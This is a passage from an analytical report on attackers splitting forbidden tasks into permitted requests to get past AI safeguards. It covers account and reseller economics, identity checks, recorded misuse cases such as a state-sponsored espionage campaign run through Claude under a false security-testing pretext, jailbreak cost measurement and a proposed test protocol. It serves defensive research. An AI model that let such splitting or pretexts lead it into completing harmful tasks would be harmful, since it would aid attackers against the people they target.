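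Even these estimates may be too high, because several accounts can share one phone number. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) call a design's assumption that an attacker pays in full for every account its per-identity cost guarantee, and ask when it fails. If a number costs K, supports m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then pricing each account separately can overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of up to

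(K + c) / (K/m + c).

If each account has 50 cents of other costs, an account with its own $3 phone number costs $3.50, while one that shares the number with four others costs $1.10, a factor of about 3.2. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues find factors between 1.6 and 4.3.

If the price of a phone number rises by $10, an honest person with one account pays the full $10, while an attacker with five accounts on the number pays $2 per account. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number instead removes this discount and costs the honest person nothing. But a company can limit sharing only on its own service. A SIM card can pass checks on hundreds of platforms, as the Cambridge researchers point out, so sellers can recover its cost elsewhere.

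### Buying access without opening an account

An attacker may not need to open any accounts. Resellers, also called relays or transfer stations, forward customers' requests to an AI company through their own accounts and pass back the answers. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a large public market in which developers buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. The discounts come from free credits for new accounts, subscriptions split among many users, stolen payment cards and, reportedly, the sale of customers' conversations.

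Resellers undermine both kinds of record-keeping. A reseller's account mixes requests from unrelated customers, and one customer's requests may be scattered over many accounts. Only the reseller, not the AI company, knows which customer made each request.

The reseller can read everything that passes through it and may supply a weaker model than the one advertised. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Answers to factual questions differed measurably from those of the official service at seven of the ten cheap resellers, but at only two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, and with so few resellers the gap between the groups could be due to chance. Still, an attacker who relies on the protected model for the hard steps has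 reason to prefer a more expensive source.

Enforcement may push prices up. In May 2026, www1.ru's *The Game is Over* reported that resale prices for ChatGPT subscriptions in Russia had risen severalfold after OpenAI tightened its checks on shared accounts. The report relies on a Telegram channel, so it is weak evidence. Qian is more sceptical about bans, and writes that suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of losing an account.

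### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began requiring some users to provide a government document and a live photograph, which are harder to produce in bulk than a phone number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check applies to a few uses, such as access to certain capabilities, and to accounts selected by its routine integrity checks.

Attackers can respond by paying real people to pass the check. Qian reports that agents recruit them in lower-income countries, and that sellers earlier offered iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Recruits may later find that someone has used their faces for fraud. Banks have stricter checks than most online services. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes how investigators at Resistant AI made a purchase to test whether criminals can buy bank accounts that have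 already passed these checks.

None of these prices is for an identity-checked account with a leading AI company. The nearest example is an account at an AI video service, which a seller offered for $40 to investigators from the identity-software company Okta. The seller was a scammer, so the $40 can't be used to estimate what a working account costs. Buyers in a market full of scammers also pay more than the listed prices suggest.

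Attackers who steal an account avoid the check altogether. Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that malicious software can copy a session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in. Anyone with a valid token can use the account without a password or a second login step. Okta's analysts examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of unexpired tokens for technology and AI companies. A stolen account also has a history, so the thief would benefit from any rule that favors familiar users.

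Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and says it has not seen them used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. The company sells passkey systems, and attackers have had little reason to defeat passkeys while most services don't require them.

### Trusted access

In 2026, AI companies began offering more capable or less restricted models to people who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for customers who authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

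To get OpenAI's trusted cyber access, individuals must pass a government identity check and know-your-customer screening, the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, which OpenAI required existing members to have by October 1. Members who don't meet the security requirements return to standard access. Requests must concern systems the user owns or has permission to test.

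Anthropic started with a much shorter list. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to a small group of organisations. By June about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In August the company made the next version available through its own security product and said it would extend access to partners' tools, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

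Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program offers different access for defence and for red teams, who attack systems with their owners' permission. Members must let Anthropic retain data so that it can watch for misuse, with some exceptions for internal work. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application. Under this kind of scoped authorisation, a verified identity unlocks only a stated kind of work, so a stolen or rented identity is less useful to an attacker if the company can tell when a request falls outside the approved scope.

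In the theorem's terms, these schemes make honest specialists recognisable. A provider can then restrict a sensitive step for everyone else without blocking the people who most often need it. This brings the provider closer to the arrangement in which stopping one-attempt attacks meant losing 0.80% of honest requests. The schemes also make retries more expensive, because a banned attacker needs another person's documents and another security key. Before, a 26-cent phone check might have been enough.

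So far, however, the schemes mainly cover work that the companies would otherwise refuse, while a reduction uses pieces that an ordinary account can get. To make reductions harder, a provider would have to put some of those pieces behind the identity check too. Restricting one necessary piece would be enough to block a task, though an attacker might find another way to split the task without it. The best piece to restrict is the one that the fewest unverified people need, but those people might still include students, hobbyists and anyone without accepted documents.

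## Task splitting in recorded misuse

Real attackers choose their own tasks and methods, which researchers choose in an experiment. Records of attackers' behaviour can therefore show whether they reduce forbidden tasks to permitted ones and how much effort they put into it. Most of these records come from AI companies, which describe accounts they have banned, and from security researchers who find files that attackers have left exposed.

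In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people it considered malicious. AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex keep these logs on the user's own machine. Some of these people had split risky work across several sessions and files, which Talos calls an effective way past the safeguards. Others claimed to own the system they were attacking, and in many cases the model did not require proof. Talos lists ownership claims among the most common methods but gives no counts, so we can't tell how often attackers split tasks.

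### Splitting and false pretexts

A false pretext is a lie about why the user wants something, such as a pupil claiming to be the teacher. Splitting a task requires no lie, so the two need different defences. A service could stop false claims of ownership by asking for proof, but it can hardly ask for proof from everyone with an ordinary question.

Several of the Talos cases involved a pretext and little or no splitting. One Chinese-speaking user described an operation against live camera and AI services as a hacking competition. The operation ran in just two long sessions, in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. Another user asked for a tool that floods a network with traffic, supposedly to test protection for a home network. The model built it and objected only after the conversation made the real purpose clear.

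The clearest example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins unattended over several months, mainly in Southeast Asia. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles and wrote 15 playbooks for separate stages. No agent had the whole objective, and the instructions used neutral verbs. People worked out the division once and reused it, as in the manual splitting that Jones and colleagues tested.

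Talos found little or no sign that any model objected, but it also notes that toolkits like this can run on private models that don't refuse requests. The lack of objections therefore only supports the conclusion that splitting got past safeguards to the extent that the agents used protected models.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software had Claude split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and give them to other copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software tracked the attack and combined the results across sessions.

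Claude split the task too, so the attackers did not need a weaker helper model for that. They also falsely told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Since the attackers used both methods at once, the case doesn't show whether splitting would have worked alone.

Anthropic estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. These times don't include building the software, which mostly connected Claude to existing open-source tools. People also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as an important discovery.

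At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second. Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that the company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. An attacker with one target and no hurry would have produced much less activity to detect.

### Refused whole, answered in pieces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes one that resembles a before-and-after comparison of task splitting. An Iranian user, working through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, built spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the user's openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the projects into what looked like ordinary web development and spread the work over smaller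 sessions.

This fits the DecompBench results, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the Iranian user's subtasks, so we can't calculate how much the splitting helped. The accounts were free, so the main burden was probably the user's time. The user had to divide the projects and assemble the results, and also had to run any live operation, since they used Claude only for building and testing.

In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work so that no single session revealed its full intent. Safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Few attackers can test the combined result this way, and asking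 Claude about the failure gave Anthropic more to detect.

People also split tasks for reasons other than concealment. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who had a lead agent divide up reconnaissance so that many agents could work in parallel. Honest programmers organise agents the same way because it is faster. Counting the incidents in which attackers split their work would therefore overstate how often they did so to get past a refusal.

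### Requests that were ordinary from the start

Some misuse consists of requests that a service would normally answer. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity.

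Nothing in these public accounts suggests that he split a task to evade a refusal. He seems to have asked directly for what he wanted to know, then obtained the materials and assembled the device himself. If a search engine would have given him the same answers, the model added little beyond convenience.

In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts used to write résumés and cover letters for invented applicants to remote jobs. The activity resembled schemes that others had linked to North Korea. Some users who seemed to have been hired then used the models to do the work and to make excuses for avoiding video calls. Refusing to help with résumés would turn away millions of honest people. The applications were fraudulent because the applicants were invented, and people still had to get through the hiring process and keep up the deception.

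A Russian buyer also made ordinary requests to Claude, asking for suppliers, price enquiries and tender documents for goods that can have military uses. Anthropic says such cases are hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But this buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A monitor that read the whole account could have used those briefings as evidence, though a more careful buyer would have written them without Claude.

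A Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps went further and divided its work among several AI providers. Claude played invented people who chatted with users, other companies' models handled images and suggested replies, and hired workers made the video calls. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception. Even a provider that linked all its own accounts would have seen only part of the operation.

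### Attackers who change models instead

An attacker can switch to a different model instead of splitting a task. In the Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking attacker tried to get a commercial model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, so the attacker switched to one without refusals, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's agent went on to copy an app's database of more than 1,300 users, without the commercial model's help.

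Attackers can also automate switching between models. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. If the other model answers what Claude refuses, such a user loses only the difference in quality between the two.

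A researcher planning risky work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked that kind of content. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If the researcher had known an easy way to split the blocked work into permitted tasks, they would have had good reason to use it. This is modest evidence that the filters made such splitting difficult, although the researcher may never have tried it.

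### What the case reports leave out

The table shows the evidence about effort in six cases from the Talos report and the two Anthropic reports.

| Case | Accounts or sessions | Work left to people | How investigators found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hephaestus | Over a dozen agents; accounts not stated | Designing the toolkit | Files left by the attackers |
| Espionage campaign | Multiple sessions; accounts not stated | 10–20% of the effort, plus building the software | Sustained activity |
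| Iranian spying software | 16 one-person organisations | Splitting, assembly and any live use | Not stated |
| Yemeni rockets | Many sessions; accounts not stated | Hardware, expertise and flight tests | Investigation of suspected weapons work |
| Russian procurement | One account | Dealing with suppliers and customers | Not stated |
| Dating apps | Many throwaway accounts | Video calls and social media follows | Not stated |

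None of the accounts says how many pieces the service blocked or how many hours people spent finding a usable split, so we can't compare the effort with that in the experiments. Even a complete record would show only one attacker's effort, and a more skilled attacker might have needed less. The espionage group, for example, attacked about 30 organisations at once, so its thousands of requests don't show how many it would have needed for one.

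The companies also don't see how attackers combine the pieces, so investigators have to work out what the pieces were for. Anthropic says it can't see what influence operations do once they go live, and it relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. A company may therefore know that an attacker got useful answers without knowing whether they led to anything.

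### Which attackers appear in the record

Anthropic warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. A separate Anthropic analysis of cyber misuse used a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is also selective, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators detected.

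Suppose 900 people use reductions by sending a few ordinary questions, and another 100 do so by running large automated campaigns. If the company detects 1% of the first group and half of the second, it finds nine people who sent a few questions and 50 who ran campaigns. Campaigns then make up 85% of the known cases, although only 10% of the attackers ran one. Someone who read only the company's reports would conclude that reductions usually take thousands of requests and elaborate software.

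The Iranian case may have been discovered partly because the user also made openly malicious requests. Someone who sent only harmless-looking pieces from the start would have left fewer refusals for an investigator to notice. Companies are therefore least likely to report the reductions that took the least effort.

The Talos logs don't depend on an AI company noticing the misuse, but they are biased in another way. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers accidentally exposed the material online. People who make that mistake are probably less careful than most, and may also word their requests less carefully. That could be one reason Talos saw so many crude ownership claims and no sophisticated disguises.

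Selection can also make AI look more important than it was. Talos describes an operator who took over other people's file-sharing software to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. The operator used AI across the same servers, but no recovered conversation directly links it to creating or deploying the mining tools. In another case, a Brazilian user had an AI assistant build and run a password-guessing tool, which tried about 1.9 million passwords without finding one that worked.

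Investigators can't measure uplift by rerunning a crime without the protected model, but the logs might give them partial evidence. They could check whether an attacker failed at a step before getting an answer, whether the answer was already easy to find, and whether another model completed the step after a refusal. For example, the Spanish-speaking attacker's switch shows that a model without refusals was good enough for that job.

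## Reduction cost as a measure of safeguard strength

Case reports rarely record how much effort an attacker spent, but testers can measure effort by attacking a service themselves. They have mostly done this for jailbreaks, and their measures leave out much of what matters in a reduction.

### Hours and dollars to a jailbreak

UK AISI times its own experts as they search for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts found a universal jailbreak for the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and getting answers to other kinds of forbidden request is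 often much easier.

Times also vary between companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team puts the time at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. More recently, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is close to the earlier seven hours, but it is for a different kind of harm, so the two figures don't show a trend.

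The experts stop the clock when the model gives answers that violate the company's policy. In a reduction, every answer complies with the policy, so the clock would keep running even after the attacker had finished the task.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against each of four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models at more than $14,200.

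That last figure depends on how long the researchers searched. When none of n attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same model.

The estimated cost also depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, which gives $24 for a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. The full report also models an attacker who tries each jailbreak on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. That attacker pays $206, and one who skips the quick trial pays $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the figures are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating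 what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI cautions that they assume an attacker with its tools.

This test would also miss a reduction. Each attack is a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and a response counts as a success only if it complies with the harmful request and contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Someone who collected those details over five separate chats could have every chat scored as a failure. For half of the test, the researchers chose requests that a user can't make harmless by rewording. This makes it clear that the model should refuse, but it probably selects for tasks that are hard to reduce.

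Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that attackers could reuse a single fixed attack on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for many requests. If a $14,200 jailbreak serves 1,000 requests, it costs about $14 per request. A reduction usually needs new subtasks for each task, so less of its cost can be spread across tasks. But a company can patch a jailbreak in a model it hosts, so comparing the two costs requires knowing how many tasks a jailbreak completes before the company patches it.

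### Computing, answer quality and bounties

Prices and working hours depend on who is attacking, so in *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations an attack requires. They attacked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, until half of their test requests had succeeded. An attack that tries stock templates needed about 23 trillion operations per request, and one that optimises the prompt mathematically needed about 400 trillion. Counting queries would not have shown this difference.

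A single graphics processor can run the attack that needs less computation in seconds, so the computing power required is unlikely to deter anyone. The same is true of most reductions. A count of operations also doesn't include the skill or time needed to prepare a competent splitter.

A jailbreak can also succeed and produce a useless answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure this loss as

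tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

where the second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. They took harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. After the researchers had told it to refuse mathematics, one jailbreak got answers but with a tax of 91%, which means that only about 8% were correct. Other jailbreaks had almost no tax. How often a jailbreak worked did not predict how good its answers were.

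The loss of performance caused by jailbreaking seems to be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus's performance by just 2%. The paper recommends that companies not rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. The loss may be larger on long tasks, since a preliminary test with an agent found an average of 40%.

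Splitting a forbidden task into permitted ones also has a tax, which tests of jailbroken answers can't measure. The jailbreak tax doesn't include the effort of finding the jailbreak, so an attack with a low tax may still take a lot of effort.

Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, are another possible measure. If a company offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it for a year, finding one may cost more than $20,000. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, so the reward may go unclaimed just because the people who found one kept quiet.

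Bounties are even less suitable for reductions, because a company can fix a jailbreak after buying it but still has to answer a reduction's harmless questions for everyone else.

### From effort to risk

Even an accurate measure of the effort an attack requires doesn't show how many attackers that effort would stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red teams can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to relate them. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is below a stated level.

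In their proposal, the company gives a red team a list of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets answered in a given time. The company assesses account bans separately and adds the time it would take to replace a banned account. It then estimates

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The company calculates this for no model, an unprotected model and a protected one. Safeguards affect only p(t), because attackers reach each stage of their work later.

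For example, suppose 100 pupils want to finish a maths project that the homework tool refuses to help with. With unrestricted help, the project would take two hours and 50 pupils would finish. Without the tool, it would take 20 hours and five would finish. If getting past the safeguards adds three hours, the project takes five hours and 20 pupils finish. The protected tool leads to 15 additional projects, compared with 45 for an unprotected one.

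If a reduction adds only one hour, and 35 pupils would spend three hours on the project, the tool accounts for 30 projects, twice the estimate.

Whether a red team would discover this depends on its rules and skills. The risk model assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. But Clymer and colleagues let testers break a request into parts and use other AI models, so a tester skilled at this could find the faster route. The remaining weakness is the fixed list of requests, because a reduction of the whole task might not need any of them. In that case, the testers' difficulties with the list wouldn't show how long the task takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative list is hard to write when there are many routes to harm.

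### The share of help withheld

The three cases in that model suggest a simpler measure for a single task. It is this report's own illustration, and nobody has tested it. It uses three costs:

- C_free, what the attacker would spend if the model helped freely
- C_alone, what the attacker would spend without the model
- C_red, the cost of the cheapest known reduction

The share of help withheld is

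(min(C_red, C_alone) − C_free) / (C_alone − C_free).

The denominator is what the model could save the attacker, and the numerator is how much of that saving the safeguard removes. The minimum is there because an attacker would do the task alone if a reduction cost more. A share of 0 means the safeguard makes no difference, and a share of 1 means the attacker gains nothing from the model.

Suppose the pupil with the fence exercise values their time at $15 an hour and each request costs 5 cents. The reduction takes six requests, because the tool refuses the first and three others produce nothing useful.

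| Route | Time | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool helps freely | 4 minutes | 1 | $1.05 |
| Reduction | 40 minutes | 6 | $10.30 |
| A textbook and no tool | 4 hours | 0 | $60.00 |

The share of help withheld is (10.30 − 1.05) / (60 − 1.05), or 16%. The safeguard makes the exercise almost ten times as expensive, but the pupil keeps 84% of what the tool could have saved. If the textbook had taken one hour, the safeguard would have withheld 66% of the help with the same increase in cost. The increase in cost alone is therefore not enough to judge a safeguard. Δ(T) and U also compare assisted and unassisted attackers, but they measure how many tasks are completed with a given allowance, not the cost of completing one.

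The costs must include failed attempts. If the reduction worked only half the time and the pupil could tell immediately when it had failed, the expected cost would be $20.60 and the share withheld would be 33%.

A measure of all of a service's safeguards together should replace C_red with the cost of the cheapest route of any kind, including jailbreaks. If the pupil can pose as the teacher and get the solution for $3, the safeguards withhold only 3% of the help. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared a small Qwen model with a version that had extra safety training. The training increased the computing needed for one attack by 43%, but increased it by only 16% for the attack that needed the least.

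The formula doesn't work when the attacker can't do the task alone at any price. C_alone is then infinite, so the share withheld is zero whether the reduction costs $10 or $1 million. One solution is to cap all costs at a set budget. With a budget of $100, the safeguard withholds 9% of the help if the attacker can use the $10.30 reduction, and all of it if the reduction costs more than $100.

### A test protocol

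Two laboratories could measure very different reduction costs for the same service if they used different helpers or tasks. The table lists the conditions a published result should state, with an example for the homework tool.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Task set | 200 exercises sampled from those the tool refuses, with an answer key |
| Helper | One named small model, with the same software in every test |
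| Budget | $100 per exercise |
| Success level | Half of the exercises solved |
| Account price | $0.26 for each new account, including replacements for banned ones |
| Benign denial rate | At most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of others |
| Date | The version of the tool and the week of testing |

The testers would report how much they had to spend per exercise to solve half of the exercises. If they ran out of money before solving half, they would report the cost as more than $100.

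The choice of tasks probably matters most. Sun and colleagues include a task in their benchmark only if the service refuses it, the helper can't complete it alone, and the helper can split it into requests that a stateless safeguard should allow. The first two conditions would suit this protocol, but the third would bias the result by excluding tasks that the helper can't split this way.

Harmless tasks would let testers check answers and publish their methods. But some methods for studying jailbreaks don't work for reductions. In one test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded school math problems to be about bombs or drug dealing, so that a model's own safety training would make it refuse. A helper could reduce such a task by replacing the bombs with, say, apples. Timm and colleagues excluded requests that rewording can make harmless, and the same rule would rule out such tasks here.

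Telling a model to refuse a harmless subject avoids the problem but doesn't test the company's filters and account reviews. For a more realistic test, a company could add a harmless subject to its real policies for a group of test accounts and train its filters to recognise that subject.

The helper model has to stay the same across tests because the results depend heavily on it. In the Microsoft study by Russinovich and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B solved far more of its CyBench candidates using GPT-5.5 than Gemma 4 12B did. A company that tested only against the smaller model would make its safeguards look much stronger.

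The number of trials needed depends on the success level. Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes 103 trials to show reliably that an attack with an 85% success rate exceeds a 75% threshold. A test with ten tasks could detect only very large differences between services.

Testers should measure the benign denial rate, the share of ordinary requests wrongly refused, at the same time as the attacks and with the same settings. Scale Labs notes that tests for wrongful refusals are often separate from jailbreak tests. When they are separate, a company could do well in both by using strict filters for the jailbreak test and lenient ones for the refusal test.

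### Where the measure can mislead

Testers can report only the cheapest reduction they know of, and someone else may find a cheaper one. The search method can matter a great deal, as it did in FAR.AI's experiments. On Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 jailbreaks (77%) were universal when an experienced attacker chose the combinations, compared with 63 of 1,000 (6%) when the combinations were random. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 2% to 46%. A result of $10 therefore shows that a reduction costs no more than $10 under the stated conditions, but a result of $10,000 may only mean that the testers were not very good at splitting the task. Companies can rely more on a high figure if several skilled teams have tried to find a cheaper reduction.

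Reduction cost also falls as open models improve. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company network. According to results published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards also allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. An attacker could therefore get about halfway without a protected model, and a refusal by one of the American models could withhold help only with the later steps.

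This is a reason to repeat the test, not a flaw in it, because a safeguard can't withhold help that is freely available elsewhere. But the share of help withheld can be misleading when free help improves. Suppose a better free model lowers the pupil's cost to $5 for the reduction and $8 for doing the exercise without the tool. The share withheld rises from 16% to 57%, even though the pupil now pays half as much. The tool also matters less, because the most it could save the pupil has fallen from $58.95 to $6.95. A test should therefore report all three costs along with the share.

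Another company's model can have the same effect. If a rival tool solves the exercise for $3, the pupil's cost without the first tool is $3. The first tool then withholds 100% of its help, but that help is worth only $1.95.

Costs also differ between attackers. A fluent pupil would need less time for every route, and a pupil with plenty of free time might not value that time. For the pupil with free time, the reduction costs 30 cents and a borrowed textbook costs nothing, so C_alone is lower than C_free and the formula gives a meaningless result. Testers would have to describe a few kinds of attacker and report a cost for each. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. To calculate total risk from these costs, a company would still need to estimate how many attackers of each kind there are and how long they would persist.

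The average cost across tasks can be high even when one task is cheap. If nine tasks cost $1,000 each and a tenth costs $10, the average is $901, but an attacker who would accept any of them pays $10. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computing needed to break a single model varied by up to five times between kinds of harm. The dollar estimates for Grok 4.5 varied much more, from $102 for chemical weapons to more than $14,200 for biological ones. An attacker with a specific aim can't switch to the cheapest task, so both the typical cost and the lowest are useful. The lowest cost should be measured a second time, because one lucky success among many tasks can make a task look cheaper than it is.

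A company could also improve its score by blocking honest users. A homework tool that refused every mathematics question would give no help to the pupil with the fence exercise, or to anyone else. The protocol therefore limits the benign denial rate. The limit on matched benign requests matters most, because refusing them would barely change the overall average.

Limits on benign denials would not stop a company from tuning its filters to a known set of test tasks. Testers could keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the company trains its safeguards on the red team's requests only through its normal process for fixing flaws. It also pays testers for getting past the safeguards and gives them no shares in the company.

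### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also measure security by how much work an attack takes, which they call the work factor. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years. This figure holds only if nobody knows a better method than guessing, so it too depends on the best known attack.

People have more reason to trust a cipher's security than an estimate of reduction cost, because breaking a cipher is a precisely specified problem. Anyone can check whether a key decrypts a message. Researchers can attack a cipher on their own computers without harming anyone, publish what they find, and build on decades of failed attempts. By contrast, experts may disagree about whether a partly correct plan completes a forbidden task, and the cost of a reduction depends on who splits the task. Publishing a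 lower-cost reduction could also help attackers, so fewer people can check the result.

The cipher also has a much larger margin for error than the homework tool. If someone found an attack on the cipher that was a thousand times faster than guessing, it would still take about 2¹¹⁸ operations, far beyond any computer. The homework tool increases the pupil's work only tenfold, so a reduction that took a tenth of the work would leave the pupil doing no more than if the tool had helped freely.

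A cryptographer can widen the margin by adding one bit to the key, which doubles the work of guessing it and is hardly noticeable to the people who use the cipher. An AI company that wants to raise the reduction cost may have to refuse more requests from honest people or ask them for identification. It therefore can't easily maintain a large margin, and needs a more accurate estimate than a cryptographer does of the resources an attack requires.
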